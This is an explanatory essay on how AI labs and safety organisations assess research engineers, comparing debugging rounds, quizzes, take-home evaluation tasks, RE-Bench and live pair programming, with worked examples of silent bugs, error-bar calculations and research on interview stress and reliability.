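| Measure the loss on unseen data | No better than predicting the average | Looks excellent |
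| Change a later token and compare earlier outputs | Does not apply | Earlier outputs change |
| Generate a few sentences | Does not apply | Text is poor |

Changing a later token is the most direct test for the missing mask. The candidate turns off any randomness, gives the model "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and compares the outputs at the first two positions, which should be identical. Karpathy describes a version that uses gradients. The candidate computes the gradient of the output at one position with respect to each input and confirms that it is zero for every later token.

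After finding the broadcast bug, the candidate can fix it by removing the extra dimension from the predictions. A careful candidate would also add a line that stops the program if the shapes differ, then rerun the two-example check.

### Debugging rounds at AI companies and safety organisations

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use debugging exercises, according to people who have taken them. *How to get (and ace) interviews at OpenAI!* (Sale, 2025) describes a session for OpenAI research roles in which candidates fix all the bugs in a neural-network program and may then have to add a feature. Sale, who works for Rora, compares it with DeepMind's debugging interview. Researchers told Rora that the DeepMind session was the least like the rest of the process, and that most of its bugs were "stupid" rather than "hard". A wrong array shape would be an example of a "stupid" bug.

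Exponent's *OpenAI Research Engineer Interview Guide*, from a company that sells interview preparation, gives one candidate's account in more detail. The candidate got a transformer program of about 300 lines with four marked sections, each containing one bug. After fixing the bugs, the candidate had to add a key-value cache. When a model with a causal mask generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so a program can store them and process only the newest token. To generate 1,000 tokens from a one-token prompt, a program processes 500,500 tokens without a cache (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) and 1,000 with one. The candidate can check the cache by confirming that the model's scores are the same with and without it, apart from small rounding differences.

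These accounts concern OpenAI's research roles in general, not its safety teams. OpenAI's *Interview guide* confirms only that formats vary by team and may include pair coding, take-home projects and technical tests.

Glassdoor reviews provide some evidence about interviews at FAR.AI, which works only on AI safety. In *Research Scientist Interview* (2025), someone FAR.AI hired reports spending an hour reviewing a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. In *Senior Research Engineer Interview* (2026), an unsuccessful candidate reports that the hardest interview was a review of reinforcement-learning code, which trains a model by rewarding it. Another reviewer reports that by May 2026 FAR.AI was also using a CodeSignal screen in which candidates built a reinforcement-learning program step by step, combining the growing-program format with machine-learning content.

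#### The Colab exercise for Anthropic fellows

Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program describe a 55-minute exercise in Google Colab, a service for running code notebooks in a web browser. One of these applicants, the September 2025 Glassdoor reviewer, failed the coding screen and knew about the exercise only from the invitation email.

Exponent's *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience* gives a fuller account, from someone who took the exercise. The notebook contained 20 to 30 lines of Python with two unfinished functions, and the candidate had to complete the code that ran a language model and processed its output. Anthropic told the candidate to test the notebook and its GPU beforehand so that setup wouldn't use up interview time. It also banned help from language models. The candidate compares the task to debugging, but mostly describes filling in missing code.

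Anthropic's own advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 mentions "technical assessments & interviews, and a research discussion", but doesn't give the length or content of any exercise. The details of the Colab task therefore come from two applicants' accounts, and Anthropic may have changed the task since.

It is easy to introduce a silent bug when processing a model's output. In the flattery experiment, suppose the engineer's program counts any reply containing the word "true" as agreement with a false statement. The original model usually answers "False". The flattering model disagrees just as often, but in 40 of 1,000 cases it writes "What a thoughtful question! Sadly, that isn't true." The program counts those 40 replies as agreement, so the measured rate wrongly rises from 20% to 24%. Reading a few dozen replies would probably reveal the problem. An exercise like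 this needs very little PyTorch and resembles the work of teams that mostly prompt existing models.

### Machine-learning quizzes

Quizzes test knowledge and require little code. *Applying for technical roles*, an older Google DeepMind recruitment page by Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, describes a technical quiz on computer science, statistics, mathematics and machine learning, and tells applicants to revise broadly. An engineer DeepMind hired wrote in Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2021) that the quiz lasted two hours. FAR.AI's version was an hour-long interview on machine-learning knowledge and skills. The person it hired in 2025 received a list of topics and a practice test beforehand.

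A good question tests knowledge that an engineer would use to notice a fault. For example, an interviewer could ask whether a starting loss of 2.3 is suspicious for a model that sorts images into ten classes. It isn't, because a model that assigns equal probability to each class has a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. A starting loss of 7 would mean that the untrained model puts most of its probability on wrong classes, perhaps because the engineer initialized its parameters badly.

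But a quiz also tests recall under pressure, which is less relevant to the work. Sapora failed to explain in an interview how the two directions of KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, affect what a model learns. The topic had come up in two of Sapora's papers. At work, a researcher who couldn't recall this would look it up in a few minutes.

Google DeepMind's safety team has since moved away from interviews that require broad revision. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe a short screening interview that tests applicants on "a few things that matter to us" and is designed not to reward a lot of practice. They don't publish the questions, so outsiders can't tell how well this design works.

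### Research skill or recent practice

None of the accounts above includes figures linking scores on these exercises to later research, so the case for using them rests on how closely they resemble the job. In particular, they include steps at which real experiments fail.

Writing attention doesn't very closely resemble the job, because most safety engineers use existing models whose attention code other people have already tested. Silent bugs are also more common outside the model. *torchtest2* classifies six of its nine silent PyTorch bugs as outside the model, in places such as the data handling and the training loop, as were 15 of 18 silent errors in another collection. These samples are small, but they suggest that an employer should put most of its planted bugs in the data, the training loop and the measurements. The broadcast loss bug would be a good choice.

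#### The advantage of having practised

Sapora says that people who work on machine learning every day may still not be ready to write attention from scratch, and recommends at least a month of regular study. Sapora also knows extremely impressive researchers whom employers rejected because they hadn't prepared. If experienced researchers can fail for that reason, the exercise partly measures preparation. Newcomers are at a greater disadvantage. FAR.AI encourages strong software engineers who are new to machine learning to apply, but they would probably find a timed reinforcement-learning screen harder than equally able people who had written a similar program the month before.

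This objection is weaker for debugging. Sapora found debugging interviews especially hard to practise for, because language models couldn't reliably produce convincing faulty programs. He suggests reviewing one's own code or a friend's, which is also part of the job. But some debugging skill is easy to teach. A candidate who has never heard of training on a tiny batch may learn the trick in five minutes. Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021), in *UMLAUT*, found that 15 people given faulty deep-learning programs fixed significantly more bugs with a tool that offered error messages linked to tutorials.

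An employer could therefore give every candidate a one-page list of common checks and let them look up PyTorch commands. The score would then depend more on choosing the right check and interpreting the result. Farquhar and Shah go further and allow unlimited help from coding agents in every engineering interview, so candidates gain very little from remembering the name of a PyTorch function. However, Google DeepMind tells applicants in general not to use AI tools in interviews unless told otherwise.

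#### The guarantee that a fault exists

A planted bug creates a different problem, because the candidate knows it is there. In the OpenAI exercise that Exponent describes, the candidate also knew which four sections to search and could stop after finding one bug in each. In research, an engineer who gets a strange result doesn't know whether it comes from a bug or is a discovery.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose bugs cause 30% of a team's surprising results, and a set of checks finds 80% of those bugs without any false alarms. If the checks find nothing, the chance that a bug caused the result falls to

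$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7}\approx 0.08$$

Once the chance of a bug has fallen to 8%, the engineer should probably stop searching and start testing explanations for the result. In the interview, there is certain to be a bug, however many checks find nothing, so the candidate should always keep searching. The exercise therefore rewards persistence but can't show whether a candidate knows when to stop.

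Debugging exercises are useful practice at finding faults, but the interviewer has already told the candidate to suspect one. An engineer who debugs well once someone has pointed to the right section may never think of looking there unprompted. Engineers should arguably be more suspicious than they usually are, even of established code. *TTrace* (2025) reports three previously unknown silent bugs in the latest stable releases of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

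Code review comes closer to real work because a pull request may contain several faults or none, but most candidates will assume that the interviewer has hidden something. A better solution is to mix faulty notebooks with sound ones that look wrong. A sound notebook might, for instance, show a higher loss on the training examples than on unseen ones. Dropout can cause this even when the data is correct, because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training but not testing. The candidate could measure the training loss again with dropout off and see whether the gap disappears. The employer should give credit for that check as well as the verdict, since a candidate who guesses will be right about half the time.

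## Take-home engineering tasks

An employer can plant a fault in a take-home task without telling candidates, because the stated assignment is to answer a question or build something. Unlike candidates in a debugging interview, who know the program contains a fault, these candidates find it only if they notice that a result looks wrong.

Candidates spend much of a short test getting started. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reviewed 50 recordings of professionals doing software tasks for METR. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Unfamiliar code slows people down much more. When outside contractors fixed issues in one of METR's own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took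 a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR tried this on only a handful of issues. Still, every new employee has to learn an unfamiliar codebase, and an hour-long interview leaves little time to watch someone do it.

With a few hours, candidates can also choose what to measure, whereas most one-hour exercises specify it. A 25-minute mistake takes up nearly half of a 55-minute interview but only a twelfth of a five-hour project, so the longer task lets the employer see whether the candidate recovers. The candidate also has to explain the result in writing to someone who wasn't there, and Perez finds that researchers leave out important details when they do this.

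### Published versions

*Our Hiring Process*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the longest of the tasks below. Epoch's page and Apollo Research's have no publication dates, so the table gives dates when they were online.

| Employer | Date | Length | Description | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Online October 2026 | 2 to 2.5 hours | Independent exercise close to the daily work | Interviews for the role, then one with leadership |
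| Anthropic, Fellows Program | Applications to August 2025 | 5 hours | Research-focused project | 30-minute review |
| Epoch AI | Online December 2024 | 5 to 10 hours, paid | Skills assessment, graded anonymously | Two-week work trial for one to three finalists |
| Epoch AI | Online June 2025 | 5 to 10 hours, paid | Skills assessment, graded anonymously | Job offer |

Apollo uses its task to decide who gets the longer interviews, while at Anthropic and Epoch the task came near the end of the process. Another version of Epoch's page, online in July 2025, also included an earlier screening task that took between 20 minutes and a few hours. Anthropic's advertisement for its 2026 cohorts doesn't mention a five-hour project.

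None of these employers publishes its task or its scoring scheme. The example below is therefore invented, but it fits the descriptions.

### A small evaluation and its scoring

An employer might give candidates three hours, some API credit for a commercial language model, and a repository with about 200 lines of code. The assignment is to measure how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees with it. The repository contains 250 multiple-choice questions, each in four wordings, and functions that send a conversation to the model, store the reply, and extract the chosen letter. Candidates submit their code and a one-page summary for a colleague who will decide whether to run a larger study.

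The employer has planted a fault in the storage function, which files each reply under the question alone:

```python
key = question                     # supplied code
key = json.dumps(conversation)     # repaired code
```

When the candidate's program sends the user's objection, the function finds that the question already has a saved reply and returns the model's first answer again. The program runs without errors and reports that the model changed its answer in 0% of cases. A hurried candidate might praise the model for standing firm, but anyone who reads a few of the conversations will see that the second reply repeats the first word for word.

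Two candidates, Farah and Gil, find and fix this. In both runs, the model answers 800 of the 1,000 prompts correctly. For simplicity, suppose these 800 are all four wordings of 200 questions. When the user replies "I don't think that's right", the model gives up 160 of its 800 correct answers. Both candidates report a headline figure of 20%.

Farah's summary stops there. She concludes that language models abandon a fifth of their correct answers under social pressure, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Her code is tidy and her chart is good.

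Language models choose their words partly at random, so some of the 800 correct answers were lucky guesses, and the model would get some of those questions wrong on a second attempt even without the objection. To measure this, Gil sends the same conversations with a neutral message, "Please answer the question again", in place of the objection. The model then gets 96 of the 800 questions wrong, or 12%, so the disagreement itself explains only 8 of the 20 percentage points.

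#### Error bars on the difference

Gil used the same prompts for both messages, so he can compare them prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because it usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing two averages. The model gave up its answer after both messages on 60 prompts, only after the objection on 100, and only after the neutral message on 36. The standard error of the 8-point difference is

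$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{100+36}{800}-0.08^2}{800}}\approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would have given 1.8.

But the 800 prompts contain only 200 different questions, and the model will tend to treat four wordings of one question alike. With m wordings per question and a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard error has to grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

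If ρ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.6 and the standard error rises to 2.3 points. Gil reports a difference of 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 12. The correction can be larger. Miller found that it tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Farah ignores the repeated wordings, so her error bar is too small. Professionals often make similar mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An employer who rejected every candidate who made this error would therefore reject many competent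 people. Farah's missing comparison is more serious, because her readers will think the effect of disagreement is two and a half times its estimated size.

#### Limits and marks

Gil ends his summary with what he doesn't know. He tried only one model and one form of disagreement. The neutral message may hint that the first answer was wrong, in which case 8 points is an underestimate. He also ran out of time to check whether the model gives up wrong answers when challenged. If it does, its behaviour would look more reasonable.

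He could also have run a positive control, a test in which the right result is known in advance. If the user tells the model to choose a different letter, the program should record a change almost every time. A rate of 70% would suggest that the function misreads many of the letters.

The employer's rubric, written before anyone reads a submission, might give these marks:

| Criterion | Maximum | Farah | Gil |
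|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs and measures what the assignment asks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Comparisons and checks rule out other explanations | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Error bars suit the data | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Conclusions are no stronger than the evidence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Someone else can follow and rerun the work | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 18 |

An automatic test that checked only the headline figure would give Farah and Gil the same score, and a grader in a hurry might well prefer Farah's cleaner code and bolder conclusion. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a team that maintains shared software for years would probably give more than two points for code that others can rerun.

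Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, appears to look for similar things. In its advice to applicants, it says relatively few candidates can explain why they made each design choice, what the limitations are and how they would improve the work with more time.

### What experts achieve in eight hours

METR has tested experts on much longer tasks with RE-Bench, which its researchers built to compare AI agents with people on machine-learning research engineering. The benchmark has seven environments, each with a goal, starting code and automatic scoring. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

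A score of zero means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of one means doing as well as the reference solution. METR's Neev Parikh explains in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the reference solution came from the task's designer, who had typically worked on it for a few days to a week. Matching that solution in eight hours is impressive, and the 24% figure shouldn't be read as a pass rate.

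More surprisingly, roughly 13 of the 71 attempts scored zero, although the participants were experienced and had a full working day. Kwa and colleagues note that they could also use AI tools. Most of those who scored zero would presumably have done useful work in a research team, so an employer who sets a difficult open-ended task and looks only at the final score will reject some good engineers. This is another reason to read the write-up.

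#### Where the experts came from

According to Parikh, some experts were people METR's staff knew professionally, some were graduate students from top PhD programmes, and the rest were applicants for METR's own machine-learning engineering jobs who had already passed earlier rounds. For these applicants, RE-Bench was in effect a take-home task.

This makes it hard to compare the three groups fairly. Unlike friends of staff members, applicants had a job at stake and had passed a hiring screen. METR also tried to match tasks to people's backgrounds, for example by giving a fine-tuning task to someone who had done a lot of fine-tuning. If one group had more specialists in writing fast code for graphics chips, its results could differ partly because its members were given different tasks.

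The tasks are certainly varied:

| Task | What the expert has to do |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing what it does |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast low-level code for a graphics chip |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one |
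| Restricted Architecture | Build a language model without division or exponentiation |
| Finetune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old model into a good chatbot |
| Rust Codecontest | Prompt and guide GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems |

The last two tasks are fairly close to the work of a safety team that fine-tunes and prompts models, but many people on such a team would never write a kernel. Scores aren't directly comparable across tasks because each depends on how good that task's reference solution is. An expert who gets 0.5 on the kernel task hasn't necessarily done as well as one who gets 0.5 on the chatbot task.

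#### Judging someone on one task

The 61 experts made 71 attempts in total, so at least 51 of them did only one task. RE-Bench therefore provides very little evidence on whether someone who does well on one task would do well on another. The 82% figure also comes from people whom METR had tried to match with tasks that fit their experience. If an employer gives every applicant the same task, it will fit some applicants' experience and not others', so differences in scores will partly reflect who already knew the topic.

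Setting two different tasks and averaging the scores would improve validity. If each task has a validity of 0.3 and the two correlate at 0.4, their average has a validity of about 0.36, by the formula for averaging two coding tests.

Every new task takes time to understand. According to Parikh, people made little progress in their first two hours on RE-Bench because they were reading, researching and familiarizing themselves with the task. One eight-hour task of this kind leaves about six productive hours, while two four-hour tasks leave four. A task of Apollo's length would leave almost none, so it has to be much simpler to start, with a small repository and a narrow question. In a fixed number of hours, an employer probably learns more from two such small tasks than from one large one, unless the job consists of long projects.

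### Costs for candidates and employers

Many engineers dislike take-homes. In a post about its test for performance engineers, Anthropic says the format has a bad reputation because employers usually set generic problems that are boring and filter candidates poorly. Candidates seem to prefer tests that are relevant to the job. Romaniuk cites a meta-analysis of 86 samples in which people generally viewed interviews and work samples more favourably than tests less related to the job. In *Constructive Patterns for Human-Centered Tech Hiring*, Araújo, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 early-career technology workers in Brazil, some of whom praised technical tests that resembled daily work. Even candidates who find a task fair may still resent spending a weekend on it.

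#### Paying for the time

Epoch pays candidates for its assessment, and METR pays them for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions. MATS planned to hold interviews or paid work tests in the first week of December 2026 for shortlisted applicants to its Residency.

METR's advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered people $100 an hour plus bonuses to attempt its benchmark tasks, which gives an idea of what expert time costs. At that rate, an assessment of 5 to 10 hours would cost $500 to $1,000 per candidate, or $10,000 to $20,000 for 20 finalists. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, but paying 300 early applicants the same amount would cost at least $150,000. An employer with that many applicants would do better to keep the first task short and save the long one for finalists.

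Useful feedback is a cheaper way to give candidates something in return for their work. Araújo and colleagues' interviewees valued specific reasons for a rejection, and one had received study material. An employer with a rubric could send rejected candidates their marks with a sentence on each. Farah would learn more from "no comparison without the objection" than from a standard rejection email.

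#### Keeping to the limit

A candidate who spends twelve hours on a five-hour project has a large advantage over one who stops on time, and the employer may never know. Candidates may also run over because the employer underestimated the task. If a maintainer can solve it in 20 minutes, an outsider could need from 100 minutes to six hours, going by METR's ratio of 5 to 18. Before using a task, the employer should time two or three people who have never seen the code.

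The employer can also release the instructions at a time the candidate chooses and close submissions when the limit expires. METR recorded people's screens and audio in other human tests, but many applicants would object to that at home. A strict page limit on the write-up is less intrusive and removes part of the benefit of working longer. Asking candidates what they would do next also helps, because those who stop on time can then show that they had thought of the next experiment.

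#### Marking and checking

Marking uses many hours of expensive staff time. If reading, running and scoring a submission takes 45 minutes, two graders who each mark all 40 submissions need 60 hours in total. If the second grader marks only the ten submissions nearest the pass mark, the total falls to 37.5 hours. Anonymous grading, which Epoch uses, adds little work and stops a famous university on a CV from influencing the marks.

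A follow-up conversation takes another half hour but shows whether candidates understand what they handed in. In *How I Actually Hire*, Arvan describes several candidates who submitted polished work and then struggled to make a targeted change or explain a design choice. An interviewer might ask Gil how his 8-point difference would change if the model had given up 150 answers after the neutral message. The difference would be 10 prompts out of 800, or just over 1 point, and he should say he would no longer claim an effect. The employer should record the rubric marks before this conversation, while the grading is still anonymous.

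#### People with little free time

Parents and people with full-time jobs may struggle to find an uninterrupted afternoon for a take-home task, whether or not it is paid. A long work trial is even harder to fit in, because an applicant may have to take two weeks off from another job. Candidates could split a take-home task into two or three sessions, as some of METR's experts did, although they could then think about the problem between sessions.

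Employers can also offer a choice of format. In 2023, Generally Intelligent let people who felt they consistently underperformed in live interviews ask for a take-home coding exercise instead. Employers that set take-home tasks could likewise offer a live interview to applicants who can spare an hour but not an evening. Offering both makes results harder to compare, because the two formats test slightly different skills. For most applicants, a shorter task is a simpler solution, and a well-chosen question with 200 lines of code can still distinguish Farah from Gil.

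## Pair programming and coding in front of an interviewer

A take-home submission shows what a candidate produced, but not how. Gil may have spotted the storage fault in two minutes, or only after two hours of confusion. In a live session, the interviewer can see which it was and how the candidate responds to questions or suggestions, although being watched changes how people work.

Employers use two live formats. In pair programming, two people write one program together, usually taking turns at the keyboard. *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming* (2025) quotes Kent Beck, who developed the Extreme Programming method: "It isn't one person programming while another person watches." In the other format, the candidate programs while the interviewer watches, takes notes and says little. Candidates should ask which format to expect, because a partner would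 find "Do you know whether this list includes the last item?" a sensible question, but a silent examiner may treat it as a gap in knowledge.

Most engineers get little practice at pairing. *Integrating Pair Programming as a Work Practice* (2025) cites a study at Microsoft in which 22% of participants had tried it and only 3.5% were using it on their current project.

### An hour on a small experimental codebase

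Suppose a safety team uses one language model, the grader, to read transcripts of another model's behaviour and flag the harmful ones. The repository contains 150 lines of Python and 100 transcripts that people have judged harmful. With the old prompt, the grader flagged 90 of them. Then a colleague rewrote the prompt so that the grader explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, and now it flags only 70. The interviewer and the candidate, Hana, have an hour to work out whether the team should go back to the old prompt. These two lines cause the trouble:

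```python
reply = grader.generate(prompt, max_tokens=50)
flagged = "UNSAFE" in reply
```

Fifty tokens were enough for a one-word verdict, but many replies now reach that limit during the explanation, before they give a verdict. The program counts a reply without a verdict as not flagged.

The first five minutes show whether Hana understands the question. Yong and Joseph say a strong answer to an open-ended safety research question could restate the question, identify what one needs to know first, propose a concrete first step and name uncertainties. Hana might ask whether anything besides the prompt changed. A candidate who immediately starts rewriting the prompt has assumed it is at fault. Hana might also ask for some harmless transcripts, because a grader that flagged everything would score 100 out of 100 on the transcripts she was given.

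Hana spends the next ten minutes reading the code. If she says "I'm assuming every reply contains a verdict", the interviewer learns that she has noticed the assumption and can see whether she checks it. A candidate who reads in silence may have noticed it too, but the interviewer can't tell.

At about minute 15, the interviewer suggests that explaining its reasoning makes the grader more lenient, which is plausible but wrong. It would be better for Hana to check this by reading five of the replies the program didn't flag, which takes a minute or two, than to accept it and spend 20 minutes adjusting the prompt.

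If she is still stuck at minute 22, the interviewer asks how one of those replies ends. Hana opens it and sees that it stops in the middle of a sentence. The interviewer learns more from what she does next than from whether she needed the hint. A candidate who raises the limit to 60 tokens and checks nothing further has followed the hint without understanding it. Hana counts the cut-off replies and finds they make up 24 of the 30 the program didn't flag.

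By minute 35, the interviewer has the keyboard and writes a line that drops the 24 incomplete replies. The grader flagged 70 of the remaining 76, or 92%, so the interviewer proposes keeping the new prompt. Hana should object, because the grader may write longer explanations for difficult transcripts, which would make the missing 24 harder than average. If it would have flagged only 15 of them, the total would be 85, and the old prompt would still be better. She suggests rerunning the 24 with a higher limit. This is a small test of whether she can follow Yong and Joseph's advice to hold her position when pushback isn't compelling and change it when it is.

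In the last ten minutes, Hana explains the result as if to a colleague who missed the session, and says what she would change. One good change would be to make the program stop when a verdict is missing.

An interviewer who only watched would have seen Hana ask questions and read the code, but not how she reacted to a wrong theory and a premature conclusion. However, an interviewer who pairs with her has to judge how much of the result was her own work.

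### Imbue's two live interviews

Generally Intelligent, now called Imbue, uses both formats. The first is a 45-to-60-minute coding interview with problems similar to LeetCode's medium-to-hard ones. Candidates share their screen, work in their usual programming environment and may look things up, but may not use coding assistants. The interviewers' only job is to run these interviews, which should make the interviews more consistent, but means the interviewers can't answer questions about the company's research. Imbue says that success on these problems predicts success in its daily work, but publishes no figures.

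The next stage is a collaborative interview of 60 to 90 minutes with a senior member of the technical staff. The candidate and interviewer choose a problem that neither has seen and try to solve it together. It is much harder than the first one, and Imbue doesn't mind if they write little code. The final stage is a paid two-day trial on a live project.

Choosing a problem that is unfamiliar to the interviewer is clever, because the interviewer can't steer the candidate towards a memorised answer and may get stuck too. But it makes candidates harder to compare, because one may get a problem that suits them and an interviewer who has a good idea early on, while another gets neither.

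The unfamiliar problem also reduces a risk found in ordinary pairing. *Managing Power Gaps as an Element of Pair Programming Skill* (Ververs, Berger and Prechelt, 2025) analysed 21 recorded sessions at German software companies. When one partner knew more and behaved like a superior, the other often became defensive or withdrew. In one session, a developer kept lecturing a colleague about how to compare two arrays. The colleague stopped listening, and the pair chose the less suitable function even though the first developer had explained the better one. This could easily happen in an interview, where the interviewer usually knows the problem better and influences who gets the job, so a candidate who goes quiet may be reacting to the interviewer.

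Safety organisations publish less about their live interviews. Neither METR nor FAR.AI explains whether the interviewer contributes. Pairing would resemble part of the job at FAR.AI, which promises mentorship through code review and pair programming in its research engineer advertisement.

### How much being watched lowers scores

Mahnaz Behroozi and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on this, *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (2020). The full study is also a chapter of Behroozi's dissertation, *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process* (2022). Computer science students had 30 minutes at a whiteboard to write a program that finds the longest stretch of text with no repeated character, such as "abc" in "abcabcbb".

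One group of students explained their thinking aloud with an experimenter nearby. If a student asked whether the code looked right, the experimenter replied only, "Complete to the best of your ability." The other group worked alone in a closed room and didn't have to talk.

| | Watched | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 26 | 22 |
| Solved the problem | 10 (38%) | 14 (64%) |
| Median tests passed, out of 3 | 1 | 3 |
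| Mean tests passed, out of 3 | 1.58 | 2.29 |
| Median frustration and stress, from 1 to 21 | 11 | 7 |

The test scores leave out three students who ran out of time. Behroozi and colleagues conclude that being watched cut performance by more than half, which is true of the median. The mean, which is probably a better guide when scores can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, fell by 31%. The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but its size is very uncertain. The gap in the share who solved the problem is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 53.

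The watched students also had to talk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an observer from the effect of thinking aloud. In *Asynchronous Technical Interviews*, Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) tried to separate them by comparing 24 of the watched students from 2020 with 24 students who recorded themselves thinking aloud alone. Raters judged 83% of the solo explanations effective, against 54% of the watched ones. Half of the solo students checked their code against an example, compared with 21% of the watched students. This suggests the observer is a large part of the problem. But the solo students worked on different coding problems, had an hour instead of 30 minutes, and used an online editor instead of a whiteboard, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the original experiment.

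#### Experienced engineers

Experienced engineers might be less affected than the students, since many have explained code to colleagues for years. But they might be more affected, because they have a real job at stake rather than course credit, and some senior engineers haven't had an interview in a decade. The experimenter also stayed silent, and Behroozi says it is unclear whether an interviewer who joined in would have helped or harmed performance.

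Observation is a problem for an employer when it lowers some good engineers' scores much more than others' and so changes their ranking. If it lowered every candidate's score by one test out of three, the employer could lower the pass mark and choose the same people. Each student in the experiment worked in only one setting, so the results can't show how the ranking would have changed. The results for women hint that the effect may be uneven: all four who worked alone solved the problem, and none of the five who finished while being watched did. However, the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and nine people are too few to establish much.

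### Stress tolerance and explaining one's work

Critics of live coding argue that it favors people who stay calm in front of strangers. Defenders reply that research engineers have to explain their reasoning to colleagues, so an employer should see them do it. Both sides are partly right, but the defenders' argument supports live coding less strongly than they think.

Hana's colleagues will need her to explain why she distrusts the 92%, but rarely while she is still working it out in front of someone she has just met who is deciding whether to hire her. Perez gives clear communication only 5% of the weight, but it counts for far more than that in a session where nervous candidates can neither think nor talk well.

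Behroozi distinguishes time pressure, which engineers face at work, from stage fright, which may appear only in an evaluation. An employer can test how candidates handle time pressure by setting a deadline and letting them work unobserved. Practice reduces stage fright, but Behroozi cites a Google manager's estimate that this takes about 40 practice interviews. Needing that many favours people with free time and someone to practise with.

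The defenders' argument is strongest for teams that pair most days. But Ververs and colleagues treat pairing as a separate skill from general software development, so even for these teams, a poor session may show only that a good engineer hasn't learned to pair yet.

### Agreement between interviewers

A live session is also less useful if another interviewer would have reached a different verdict. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 estimates covering 32,428 people in job interviews generally. Interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.74 on average when they sat on the same panel, but at 0.44 when they interviewed the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, so a candidate's bad day lowers all their ratings, while separate interviewers see the candidate on different days and often ask different questions.

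Suppose each interviewer passes half of the candidates and ratings are normally distributed. At a correlation of 0.44, two interviewers would disagree about just over a third of candidates. At 0.74, they would disagree about just under a quarter. Averaging several separate interviews helps. If single interviews correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k interviews is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

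With r at 0.44, this gives 0.61 for two interviews and 0.76 for four.

Data on coding interviews come mostly from interviewing.io, a company that sells interview practice. Lerner analysed 299 of its interviews up to January 2016 in *Technical interview performance is kind of arbitrary. Here's the data*. Fairly strong candidates, with an average technical score of about 3 out of 4, failed as much as 22% of the time. At a 22% failure rate, a candidate would pass all of four independent interviews only 37% of the time. The figures come from the company itself, which benefits if readers conclude that they need more practice. The candidates were also practising, so they may have improved between interviews.

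Interviewers can also agree with each other and still be unfair. *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025) analyzed 60,000 mock coding interviews on another practice platform. Interviewers rated women's code about 0.12 standard deviations lower than men's, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for an objective measure of code quality. If ratings are normally distributed, a pass mark that admits 20% of men would admit about 17% of equally good women. Longer interactions widened the gap, and it disappeared when other evaluators rated a sample of the code without meeting its author, whether or not they saw the author's first name.

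### Making a live session fairer

Behroozi recommends letting candidates work in private before they explain their solution, even if only for a few minutes. Hana could have the first 15 minutes alone with the code, then walk the interviewer through what she has found before they start pairing. The interviewer should stay reachable by chat, because one student in the private group misunderstood the question, had nobody to ask and gave up.

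Hints need a script. If one interviewer points to the raw replies at minute 8 and another waits until minute 25, the first one's candidates will look faster. For Hana's session, the script might be:

| Minute | If the candidate has not yet | The interviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Read any raw replies | "Shall we look at a few that it missed?" |
| 22 | Noticed that replies are cut off | "How does that reply end?" |
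| 28 | Found the token limit | "What decides how long a reply can be?" |

Interviewers can then use the rubric to record which hint the candidate needed and what they did with it, instead of giving a mark out of five for "debugging". Romaniuk cites advice from personnel researchers to split the judgment into parts, agree on standards in advance and combine independent ratings. To keep the ratings independent, interviewers should submit their marks before they discuss the candidate. This also brings the session closer to a structured interview, which personnel researchers rate highly.

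Amer and colleagues suggest assessing code separately from the face-to-face interview. Somebody who wasn't in the session could mark the code Hana wrote during her private period, while the interviewer marks only the conversation. Giving the interviewer objective test results is not enough, because on the practice platform this raised everyone's ratings but left the gender gap unchanged.

Behroozi also proposes an unscored warm-up with a different interviewer and a "free reset", which lets a candidate whose mind goes blank start again or switch problems without penalty. Behroozi describes all these recommendations as hypotheses that still need testing.

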